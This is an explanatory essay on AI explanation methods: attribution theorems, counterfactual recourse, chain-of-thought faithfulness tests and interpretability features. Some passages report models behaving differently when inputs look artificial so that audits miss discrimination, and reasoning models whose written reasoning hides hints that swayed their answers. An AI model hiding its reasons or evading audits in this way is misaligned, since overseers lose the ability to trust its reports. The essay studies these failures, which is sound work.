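The first function gets a score of zero even though its output is rising steeply. In the second, $x$ could be the number of credit cards an applicant holds and $x(4-x)$ the points the lender gives for them. Someone with three cards sees a score of +3 and might reasonably open a fourth, which would reduce those points to zero.

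### The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that every complete and linear method has this problem. They treated the use of an attribution as a hypothesis test, in which a user decides between two claims about how the model responds to one feature near the input, for example that the output rises or that it falls as the feature increases. The user may apply any rule, including a randomized one, to turn the attribution into a decision.

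Two numbers describe how good the rule is. *Specificity* is the probability of accepting the first claim when it is true, and *sensitivity* is the probability of rejecting the first claim when the second is true. Each is a worst case over all the models for which the claim in question holds. The theorem is

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A perfect rule would score 1 on both. Tossing a fair coin without looking at the attribution scores one half on both, and no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can improve on that trade-off.

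The theorem needs two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the input, and the baseline sometimes takes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. One training example out there is enough.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave in either of the two ways near the input and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of ordinary size meet this condition.

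The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed, whatever it is, and changes the model further away. This changes the model's average on the baseline, and the right change makes the attribution equal any chosen number. A model that rises near the input and one that falls there can therefore have the same attribution, so the user's rule has to treat them alike.

The functions $x$ and $x(4-x)$ are such a pair, since both get a score of +3. A user who answers "rising" 80% of the time on seeing +3 will be right 80% of the time about the first and 20% of the time about the second, and the two accuracies sum to 100% however often the user answers "rising".

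The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, because they don't depend on a baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a gradient perfectly distinguishes a sensitive model from an insensitive one when the change to the input is small enough. For larger changes, gradients can fail too.

### How far the result reaches

The theorem is about the worst case, and the models a lender trains may be better behaved than the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues offer some evidence on the average case, using functions of the form $ax^2 - x$ at the point $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the baseline values average zero and their squares average between one half and one, the attribution has the opposite sign to the slope for more than a quarter of these functions. This is a toy family, but it shows that the failures needn't be rare.

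The theorem does not apply to linear models. An applicant who owes $6,000, when the average is $8,000, gets an attribution of +4 for debt. Dividing 4 by the distance from the average, −2 thousand dollars, gives the model's weight for debt, −2 per thousand dollars. A user who skips this division and reads +4 as "more debt is good" will be wrong even about a linear model.

Extra knowledge also helps. If the lender built the network so that more debt can never raise the score, nobody needs an attribution to learn the direction of debt's effect. The theorem also covers only the marginal version of SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional version but didn't prove one.

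To test ordinary networks, they trained ten on each of eight datasets: five tables (on wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and abalone) and three collections of small images. For 20 test cases per network, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. They then checked whether attributions could predict whether raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

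SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did much better on some tabular datasets and no better than guessing on others. On images, every method performed about as well as guessing.

I would not treat all of this as a failure of the scores themselves.

Part of the result comes from how the scores were interpreted in the experiment. In the first task, a higher score counted as evidence that raising the feature raises the output. This interpretation is common in published work, but it can mislead even on a linear model, as with the +4 for debt. The image experiments tested single pixels, whereas people usually look at whole regions of a heatmap.

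As an alternative, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. If there is a limit to how steeply the output can change, any large change must affect a range of nearby inputs, so random sampling will eventually find it. For ten features, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of cases in which a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this works for a handful of suspicious pixels but not for a whole photograph.

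### Disagreement between methods

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same prediction and get conflicting answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 21 said they had often seen this happen. One described a loan refusal in which a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

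Krishna and colleagues compared six feature-attribution methods on four datasets. On news articles, any two methods usually put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked patches of the image in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90, but two gradient-based methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001. When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

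Newer measurements are just as mixed:

- In *CID* (2025), SHAP, LIME and a method based on counterfactuals mostly picked the same top four features.
- In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), which studied credit risk, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features but ordered them differently. Owning a home came first under LIME and eleventh under SHAP.
- In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), SHAP, Integrated Gradients and another gradient-based method had correlations between 0.42 and 0.80 when they ranked 116 internal features of a language model.

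*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) found that LIME and SHAP usually identified a model's top features, but neither fully captured which way the output moved when a feature changed. The same method can also give different explanations for different models that make the same prediction. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that the top three SHAP features differed in 76.8% of such pairs.

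The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't prove that attribution methods must disagree, although *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites it as proof. Two methods could agree perfectly and still reveal nothing about the slope. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) gives a better explanation of disagreement, tracing it to two sources.

Attribution methods can give different scores that all describe the same model correctly, partly because features interact. In the two-feature example, the first feature adds 20 on its own and 40 when the second is already present, so a method that measures each feature alone gives it 20, and one that removes features from the full input gives it 40. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 30.

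The other source is dependence between features. Suppose the lender's network uses income and ignores rent, but everyone's rent is exactly a third of their income. Marginal SHAP gives rent a score of zero, while conditional SHAP splits the credit equally between rent and income because each can be calculated from the other. A developer checking which features the network uses would want the marginal scores.

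The methods that Herbinger and colleagues consider all agree when features neither interact nor depend on each other. To reduce disagreement, they divide the data into regions where interactions and dependence are weak. One of their examples contains the term $3X_1X_2$, where $X_2$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Over all the data, the effect of $X_1$ on its own averages to zero, while its effect with $X_2$ known is $3x_1x_2$. Among inputs with $X_2 = 1$, every method gives $3x_1$. Dividing the data helps a reader only if a few simple regions are enough.

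### The choice of baseline

Changing the baseline can reverse the sign of a score. Ana's income scores −5 against the average applicant but +45 against a baseline of zeros, where her debt scores −20 and her late payment −10. With the second baseline, her income looks like the strongest point in her application only because she is being compared with somebody who earns nothing.

For images, Sundararajan and colleagues suggested a black picture as the baseline, since a network recognises nothing in it. But Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient between the baseline and the image by the difference between the pixel's value and its baseline value. A black pixel therefore always scores zero, even if the network depends on it to recognise a black cat.

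In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) found a similar problem in a network that maps floods from radar images. They replaced one patch at a time and measured how much the network's confidence in the water elsewhere fell. Water is dark on radar, so when they filled a patch with the darkest value in the image, the network tended to treat it as water rather than as missing data. Dry land then appeared important almost everywhere. Deleting the regions with the highest scores did little damage at first, which suggests that the network hadn't relied on them much.

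Other replacements produced different explanations. When the replacement was the average value of dry land, water supported the prediction in some images and counted against it in others. Shuffling the pixels within each patch made the explanation highlight the shorelines. Schlegel and Hänsch advise treating the choice of replacement as part of the explanation. Sarpong and Commey make the same point about attributions in general and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices.

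### Inputs unlike any real case

Marginal SHAP combines some of Ana's values with other people's. The network may therefore have to score someone who earns $45,000 and owes $400,000, although no such person appears in the records. The network's output could be almost anything, and it still goes into Ana's scores. LIME's altered copies have the same weakness.

A dishonest lender could keep SHAP and LIME from revealing that its model discriminates. Rawal and colleagues reproduced an attack in which a model uses race or gender to decide real cases but switches to a harmless feature when an input looks artificial. In nine of ten experiments, SHAP and LIME ranked the sensitive feature first at most 5% of the time.

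Rule of Thumb avoids artificial inputs by using predictions the model has already made on real cases. It learns how much each feature value helps to predict those predictions when other features are hidden at random. In each of its developers' experiments, it ranked the sensitive feature first in more than 89% of cases.

But this method measures how informative a feature is, not whether the model uses it. In the example with income and rent, it could credit rent, which the network ignores. The two kinds of score can have opposite signs for the same person. For a 30-year-old whom a model gave a 23.5% chance of diabetes, age lowered the prediction according to Rule of Thumb and raised it according to SHAP. Learning that somebody is 30 may lead an observer to expect a lower prediction, even if changing only the age to 30 tends to raise the model's output.

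### Questions an attribution can answer

SHAP and Integrated Gradients divide the gap between a prediction and a baseline among the features, under a stated rule. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a model that sets insurance premiums. A customer who pays $200 more than average could get a list of items that add up to $200. The property that ensures they do is called completeness.

Attributions can also prove that a model uses a feature. Integrated Gradients and marginal SHAP both give zero to a feature that never affects the output. So if the time of Ana's application gets a nonzero score that isn't just sampling error, the network's output must depend on the time for some inputs. A score of zero doesn't prove that the network ignores the time, as $(x-1)^2$ shows.

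If Ana wants to know whether slightly more income would help, the lender can look at the gradient. For a larger change, it has to rerun the network with the new income.

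## Counterfactual explanations and causes in the world

A lender can rerun its model on changed inputs to search for a change that would have reversed a refusal. A statement of that change is called a *counterfactual explanation*. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such explanations for people affected by automated decisions. In its example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have offered one if their income had been £45,000. This explanation doesn't require the applicant to understand the model or the bank to reveal it.

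### The search for the nearest change

Let $f(x)$ be the score of an application $x$, and let $t$ be the score needed for approval. A counterfactual explanation is the solution of a constrained search:

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \ge t$$

In practice, Wachter and colleagues minimised $\lambda\,[f(x') - y']^2 + d(x, x')$, where $x'$ is a changed application, $d$ measures its distance from the real application $x$, and $y'$ is the score they wanted. They raised $\lambda$ until the model's score $f(x')$ was close enough to $y'$.

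Suppose a second lender grants a loan if 0.6 × income + 0.4 × savings reaches 45, with both amounts in thousands of dollars. Ben has an income of 40 and savings of 30, so he scores 24 + 12 = 36 and is 9 points short. He needs 15 more income (9 ÷ 0.6) or 22.5 more savings (9 ÷ 0.4). Which of these is "nearest" depends on the distance:

| Distance | Nearest change |
|---|---|
| Sum of the changes | Income +15 |
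| Sum of the changes, each divided by the feature's typical spread (say 10 for income and 30 for savings) | Savings +22.5 |
| Sum of the squared changes | Income +10.4 and savings +6.9 |

Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing by the spread, because this accounts for differences in scale and tends to produce explanations that change only a few features. When they used plain squared distance on a network that predicted law students' grades, the proposed changes included earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. With a better distance, the explanations for Black students still changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. An explanation that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that a prediction is independent of race, since it includes only some of the things the prediction depends on.

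Many methods restrict the search further. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2026) describes two common restrictions. *Actionability* forbids changes to features such as age or race. *Plausibility* requires the changed input to resemble real data, which would rule out a grade average of 8.4. But records of people with Ben's income and $52,500 in savings don't show that Ben can reach that amount.

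### What the advice claims

If the lender tells Ben that he would have got the loan with $15,000 more income, he could take this as any of three claims:

| Claim | Condition | What the lender has to know |
|---|---|---|
| The model would approve the changed application. | $f(x') \ge t$ | The model's output for $x'$ |
| Ben can do something that leads to approval. | $P(\text{approval} \mid x, do(a)) \ge p$ | What Ben is able to do, and how it would affect all his features |
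| Doing it would make repayment likelier. | $P(\text{repayment} \mid x, do(a)) \ge p$ | How the action would affect repayment |

The notation $do(a)$ means that Ben takes action $a$, which differs from observing people who already have the resulting features. The number $p$ is a probability that the lender regards as high enough. Researchers call advice on how to reverse a decision *recourse*.

Suppose Ben earns the extra $15,000 by taking a second job, but has to spend $10,000 of his savings on a car to get there. His new score is 0.6 × 55 + 0.4 × 20 = 41, and the lender refuses him again. If he instead gets a raise of $10,000 and saves $7,500 of it, he scores exactly 45, even though his income rises by less than the lender told him he needed. The counterfactual search misses both possibilities because it treats income and savings as independent.

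Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this assumption. They thought accurate causal models were too hard to build and explain, and that counterfactual explanations could be useful without them. They compare such an explanation to a statement about someone's beliefs. If a person trusts you only because you are a Capricorn, they wouldn't trust you if you weren't one, whether or not Capricorns are trustworthy. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) accordingly denies that these explanations are counterfactuals in the sense used in causal modelling, where a counterfactual accounts for a person's unobserved circumstances and everything else the change would affect.

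Ben could also borrow $22,500 from his brother for a week and show the lender the balance. The model would approve him, but he would be no more likely to repay. In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) give the example of a hospital that uses a model to screen visitors for Covid. Cough drops can change the prediction by suppressing a symptom, but they don't cure the infection. König and colleagues therefore recommend only actions that change causes of the outcome.

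Estimating an action's effect requires causal knowledge that the model doesn't supply and few lenders have. A graph of which variables affect which is enough to estimate the effect on a group of similar people, if no hidden factor influences several of the variables. Estimating the effect on Ben himself requires a *structural causal model*, which has an equation that determines each variable from its causes and unobserved noise.

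Lay users can easily miss these distinctions. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) describes two experiments in which 364 people were asked to advise a friend who wanted a higher salary. Some read explanations such as "If Tom had owned an office plant, the AI system would have predicted" a salary of at least £30,000. These participants were more willing to recommend the changes described than people who saw only the prediction, although they didn't consider the features better predictors. A note explaining that AI systems learn correlations removed the difference. The explanations were invented and the effect in the first experiment was fairly small, but it appeared even for features as irrelevant as the plant.

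### Advice after the model changes

By the time Ben has followed the advice, the lender may have retrained its model. Suppose the new rule is 0.5 × income + 0.5 × savings, still with a threshold of 45. If Ben has raised his income by 15, he now scores 42.5 and the lender refuses him. If he has raised his savings by 22.5, he scores 46.25 and gets the loan.

*Robust recourse* is meant to prevent this by recommending the smallest change that a randomly chosen future model would accept with high probability. Ganesh and colleagues tested three such methods on 39 datasets and found that the safer recommendations tended to lie where approved cases already dominated the data. The majority group is usually well represented there, so members of minorities often had to change more.

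They suggest that lenders should share the burden by training several equally good models and deploying the one under which the most past advice still works. If each new model has a 60% chance of approving Ben, the chance that at least one of three does is $1 - 0.4^3$, or about 94%. This calculation assumes that the models are independent draws, and it covers only Ben. The lender must deploy one model for everybody, and in the experiments past advice sometimes failed for some people even under the best model.

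Counterfactual advice can also stop working once many people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema et al., 2025) gives the example of a company that selects programmers for interviews partly by their activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. If the company advises rejected applicants to be more active, many will use tools that post automatically. Activity then stops indicating skill, and the next model gives it no weight. In an experiment based on college admissions data, retraining cut the acceptance rate of applicants who had followed ordinary counterfactual advice by nearly 80%. The rate did not fall for applicants advised to change only causes of the outcome being predicted. The experiment made misleading changes easier than useful ones, so it doesn't show how often applicants would be tempted to game a model in practice.

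Even advice to change a real cause can fail. In a case that König and colleagues constructed, 55% of applicants with a degree are qualified, and the company accepts any group that is at least half qualified. Applicants without a degree get in only if their GitHub activity shows that they are qualified. If all the rejected applicants get degrees, only about 18% of them become qualified, and the company can't tell them from other graduates. Once their new applications make up a fifth of the data, the qualified share among graduates falls to about 43%, so the retrained model rejects every graduate.

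When places are limited, advice on how to get a better decision can fail even if the model stays the same. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, points out that when many people follow advice and compete for the same places, the score needed to get one rises. A lender with money for 100 loans can't keep a promise to approve everyone who reaches a score of 45 if 150 people do.

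### The Rashomon effect

Ben's lender might have found that its old and new rules predicted repayment equally well. Equally accurate models can rely on different features, which is called the *Rashomon effect* after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If rent is always a third of income, as in the earlier example, the rules "income of at least 45" and "rent of at least 15" give the same decision on every record. But a refused applicant would conclude that they should earn more if given a counterfactual explanation of the income rule, or move somewhere more expensive if given one of the rent rule.

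*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that this is hard to avoid when features correlate. Training that involves chance and has no built-in preference between two correlated features can produce models that rank them in either order.

Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, gives an example from credit scoring. Li generated 10,000 scores from this formula, with the four features drawn independently:

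score = 850 + 2.5 × history − 15 × inquiries − 4 × delinquencies − 100 × utilisation

Li then trained five models, all with low error, and computed SHAP values for each:

| Model | Inquiries | History | Utilisation | Delinquencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True formula | 37.5 | 31.25 | 25 | 24 |
| Random forest | 35.8 | 29.6 | 24 | 22.4 |
| Support vector machine | 35.6 | 27.7 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 36.5 | 30.5 | 23.8 | 23.4 |
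| Convolutional network | 37.8 | 35.4 | 22.6 | 25.4 |
| Recurrent network | 41.8 | 31.4 | 23.7 | 22.1 |

Li concludes that a finite set of data can't determine which explanation reflects the truth, but the table shows a milder problem. All five models rank inquiries first and history second, as the formula does, so anyone who relied on the top two features from any of them would have been right. Two of the models swap the last two features, whose true values differ by only one point.

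Real data can produce larger disagreements. The news organisation The Markup audited Amazon's product rankings by training a model to imitate them. When Rawal and colleagues repeated the audit, SHAP showed that this model relied mainly on whether the brand was Amazon's own and on product reviews. SHAP gave a different explanation for another imitation that was also 69% accurate, so Amazon could have blamed either result on the choice of imitation. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026), two versions of a neural network trained from different random starting points shared, on average, only two or three of their top five features.

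The explanation method also affects how much models seem to disagree. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* examined 27 wine-quality models from two families. In practically every test case, LIME ranked the same feature first for all of them, while under SHAP the top features differed in 10–12% of comparisons. This may be partly because LIME's simple linear surrogates tend to pick out the same dominant feature whatever the model.

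Anyone who uses a model to learn about the world should compare it with other models that predict equally well. If the models use a feature differently, the data are not enough to establish its role. If they use it in the same way, the result is less likely to be a quirk of one model, but the feature still may not be a cause. For example, every accurate model for predicting Covid might rely on coughing, which is a symptom of the disease.

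Some scientists do read models in this way. Rawal and colleagues reviewed 1,151 articles that combined explainable AI with science and found that 4.9% used explanations to propose new hypotheses, mostly with SHAP. They also altered a diabetes dataset so that age no longer correlated with the disease. SHAP and LIME still gave age some importance in a model trained on the altered data. Both methods may have described the model correctly, since it could have used age in combination with other features. But a researcher who took the scores as evidence about diabetes could have been misled.

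### Karimi's causal account of explanation

Karimi (2026), in *Position*, argues that explainable AI is "causality in disguise". On this view, researchers keep disagreeing about explanations because they haven't looked for the causal model that would settle their disputes. The argument has six steps:

1. People who want explanations are asking about the data (what explains their distribution and what generates them), the model (how it turns inputs into outputs and how its parts work) or a decision (why the model made it and why another input would have changed it).
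2. Answering these six questions means describing what happens, what an intervention would do, or what would have happened otherwise.
3. The correct answer is the one that follows from the true structural causal model.
4. Someone who had that model could answer all six questions.
5. Someone with any other causal model would get at least one answer wrong.
6. Researchers should therefore concentrate on discovering causal models, even approximate ones.

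Karimi presents steps 4 and 5 as theorems, but they add little to the definitions. Step 3 already defines a correct answer as one that the true causal model gives. For step 5, Karimi assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions, which is almost the same as the conclusion. Karimi defends the theorems as describing an ideal that researchers approximate without expecting to reach, comparable to the best possible classifier in statistics.

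A more serious problem is that step 3 doesn't specify what the causal model is a model *of*. In the proof that causal knowledge is necessary, Karimi warns that a hidden factor might influence both the inputs and the output. This is a real danger in the world, where poor health, for instance, could lower Ben's income and also make him less likely to repay. But his health can affect the lender's score only through the inputs, because the computer calculates the score from them alone. If the lender changes the income on his application and reruns the model, the difference in score is the effect of that input.

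Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum had already made this distinction in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019). They used separate symbols for a person's real features and the values entered into the program. They wrote that the only causal knowledge needed to study the program is that its inputs cause its output. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) similarly treats the learned model as the causal model behind each prediction.

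Karimi partly agrees, and would answer questions about a model's internal workings with a causal model of the model itself, not of the world. The objection is that anyone who can run a model can find out how it behaves by experiment, without first discovering how the world works. This is compatible with the view that explanations involve causes. The experiments may still take a lot of computation, and a network with billions of parts needs a simpler description before anyone can understand the results.

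Karimi's case is much stronger for recourse. Finding out whether a second job would drain Ben's savings or help him repay takes evidence about borrowers, which experiments on the lender's model can't provide. Karimi concedes that methods for extracting causes from data can fail when they miss a common cause. A lender without such evidence can still tell Ben what score a higher income would have produced, but it shouldn't present this as advice.

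## Explanations of language models, from their own words and from their internal activity

Suppose the lender stops using a formula and gives Ana's whole file to a *large language model*, a neural network that learned from enormous amounts of writing to produce text one short piece at a time. The file contains letters, bank statements and staff notes, so there is no longer a fixed list of inputs to change one by one. But the model can write several paragraphs of reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before it gives a decision. This text looks like the explanation Ana asked for. Researchers who doubt it can test it or study the numbers inside the network.

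### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Ana's file includes a note from the branch manager, who thinks the lender should refuse her. The lender can delete the note and run the model again. If the model approves her without the note and refuses her with it, the note changed the decision. The lender then reads the reasoning the model gave for the refusal. If it discusses only her debt and her late payment, it is unfaithful, because it omits a factor that changed the decision.

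Turpin, Michael and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biases to the prompts, for instance by attributing an answer to an expert. The biases changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length before answering. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that, where the hint had influenced the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. When further training led a model to exploit hints more often, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

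Young repeated the experiment in March 2026 on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download:

1. Ask each model 498 questions with four possible answers.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. One hint says that a Stanford professor favours it, and another that the model itself chose it in an earlier conversation.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the answer in the hint.
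4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Five of the six hint types consisted of added text, and these produced 10,276 switches. Young graded them in two ways. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint to reach its answer. The other procedure searched for telltale phrases, such as a reference to the professor, and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three language models. These are the percentages that each procedure counted as acknowledging the hint:

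| Model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search and panel | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9 | 97.6 | +7.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9 | 94.7 | +9.8 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0 | 71.9 | −9.1 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3 | 96.0 | +20.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8 | 94.8 | +20.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1 | 91.2 | +18.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3 | 98.9 | +30.6 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 62.8 | 75.1 | +12.3 |
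| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 60.9 | 67.4 | +6.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9 | 80.2 | +23.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3 | 66.5 | +10.2 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7 | 37.1 | −2.6 |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh under one procedure and first under the other. Their results differed most for the professor hint, where Claude Sonnet 4 counted 53.9% of cases and the phrase search with its panel counted 97.3%. Reasoning can mention the professor but justify the answer on other grounds, so a reader may see the hint mentioned without learning that it determined the answer.

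DeepSeek-R1's rate of 74.8% is also nearly twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge may have accepted more as an acknowledgment, and the model may have changed in the meantime. Such a rate therefore depends on the model, the hints and the judge. The rate also varied greatly with the kind of hint. It was 35.5% when the hint was presented as the model's own earlier answer and 79.4% when it was presented as an answer obtained by breaking into the answer key. The number of parameters made little difference. All 12 models date from 2025 or early 2026, so the rates may not hold for the strongest models now in use.

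The hint may not have caused every switch. An unsure model could change its answer whenever the wording changes, and if it picked at random among the other three options, it would choose the hinted one a third of the time. Repeating the test with an irrelevant sentence in place of the hint would show how often this happens.

Users often see only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. A cruder keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, but a keyword count can't distinguish suppression from an answer that is just brief and on topic. Either way, if the lender sends Ana only the final answer, she probably won't hear about the manager's note.

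*Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that hint experiments also cover only the influences that researchers thought to plant. It describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who planted nothing and looked for contradictions in models' answers. For example, a model might answer yes both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. At least one of the arguments it writes must then be wrong, even if each looks sensible on its own.

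The text can still be useful for checking a model. If the reasoning mentions the manager's note, the lender can delete the note and see whether the model's answer changes. But the note may have had an effect even if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

The manager's note could have led to a refusal in two ways without appearing in the text. It might have made the model write more about Ana's late payment, and those sentences then tipped the decision towards refusal. Or it might have determined the decision before the model wrote its first sentence, so that the paragraphs only justified it afterwards. A hint experiment gives the same result in both cases. To distinguish them, researchers change the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes.

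*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives an example from arithmetic. A model has written that someone with 5 apples buys 3 more, which makes 8. The researchers change this step to 7 more, which makes 12, and let the model continue. If it continues with 12, the answer depends on that step, but if it continues with 8, the step was decorative. The model may also correct the discrepancy, which is harder to interpret because the step affected the text that followed but not the answer.

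A more drastic test removes all the reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. The larger of the two exceptions was Gemma 2 9B on questions about sport, where 52% changed. Replacing the reasoning with an argument for a wrong answer had more effect. It changed more than half of every model's answers on a task about spotting anachronisms, even though reasoning improved accuracy least on that task. So a model that is swayed by a bad argument didn't necessarily need reasoning to reach its original answer, and only the removal test addresses whether it did. The result may not extend to harder problems, since *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* finds that the role of the written steps varies with difficulty.

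Researchers can also follow the answer as it forms. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model would give its eventual answer if it had to stop after step $k$. The contribution of step $k$ is then $p_k - p_{k-1}$. For Ana's refusal, the values might be (these are invented):

| Reasoning so far | Probability of "refuse" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.55 |
| Summary of her income | 0.60 |
| Discussion of her late payment | 0.97 |
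| Discussion of her debt | 0.97 |
| Final check | 0.97 |

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found this pattern in several families of reasoning models. The probability usually jumped to a stable high value, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ended. Stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of performance. In Ana's case, the paragraph about her debt would then not be part of the reason for the refusal, but she couldn't tell this from the text. The final check is less clear, because a check that finds no mistake leaves the probability unchanged but might have changed the answer if it had found one.

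Hints seem to make a model's written steps matter less to its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compared a model's responses to 100 questions with and without a hint suggesting an answer. The model switched to the suggested answer on 58 questions, had already chosen it on 37, and gave a different answer on 5. Adding the hint sharply reduced the number of steps that affected the answer, even on the 37 questions where the answer stayed the same. Comparing only the answers to those 37 would not have revealed this effect.

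A justification written after a decision can still be true. If Ana's late payment determined the model's decision before it wrote anything, an explanation that names the late payment is correct, even though the explanation didn't affect the decision. The lender can check this by deleting the late payment from the file, but not by editing the explanation.

### Features, circuits and interventions

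While a language model processes text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. Each number is produced by a unit called a neuron. Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, although researchers had at first hoped that each would stand for one concept.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* illustrates the usual explanation with three neurons. When the first and second fire together, they mean "cat"; the first and third mean "chair"; and the second and third mean "bread". Activations of (1, 3, 2) then represent one part cat, (1, 1, 0), plus two parts bread, (0, 1, 1). A pattern of activations that stands for a concept is called a *feature*.

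In a real network nobody knows the patterns in advance. A common tool for finding them is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns a dictionary of patterns from which it can rebuild the activations:

$$h \approx \sum_i a_i d_i$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $d_i$ is the pattern for feature $i$, and $a_i$ is how active that feature is. Training pushes most of the $a_i$ to zero, so that a few features account for each $h$.

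The features in the dictionary come without labels, so researchers usually read the passages in which a feature is most active and guess what they have in common. These guesses have often been too simple. According to Astral Codex Ten, a feature labelled "God" might also respond to anything vaguely awe-inspiring, or to text with no apparent connection to religion, and different teams that mapped the same model got different results.

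A feature can also have a suitable name and still contribute nothing to the answer. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner asked a model for the colour of grass. Two of the active features seemed to be about green. The model still answered "green" when the researchers suppressed the first, but answered "red" when they suppressed the second. The first was connected to features for the numerical codes that programmers use for colours. When the question was about the code for green, suppressing this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

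They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which affected the answer to a given prompt, and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the candidates. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when given only the passages that activated each feature most. Adding information about each feature's connections improved the score to 0.381. So the evidence that researchers normally use to name a feature is of little help in determining whether the feature caused a particular answer, which they can test directly by suppressing it.

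A *circuit* is a group of neurons or features that together carry out a computation between the input and the output. Researchers test a proposed circuit by disabling everything else to see whether the behaviour survives, or by disabling the circuit to see whether the behaviour disappears. These deletion tests have the same weakness as those for input features, because the result depends on what replaces the deleted activity.

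Some researchers think the dictionaries are unnecessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most neurons were understandable all along. A famous neuron in an image model responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars, and researchers took this as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata re-examined the neuron and concluded that it detects a V shape. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of the items examined had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, thinks this is an important update but that the excitement about it went too far, partly because the 90% isn't directly comparable with the much lower figures from earlier work. A single description of everything a neuron responds to can also mislead,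 since a loose enough description will fit almost any collection of things.

### Several circuits for one answer

Suppose two neurons in the lender's network both fire when an applicant has a late payment, and either is enough to cause a refusal. An analyst who disables everything except the first neuron will find that Ana is still refused, and may report that neuron as the circuit. Another analyst could do the same with the second. Both experiments are sound, but each identifies only one of the two mechanisms that can cause the refusal.

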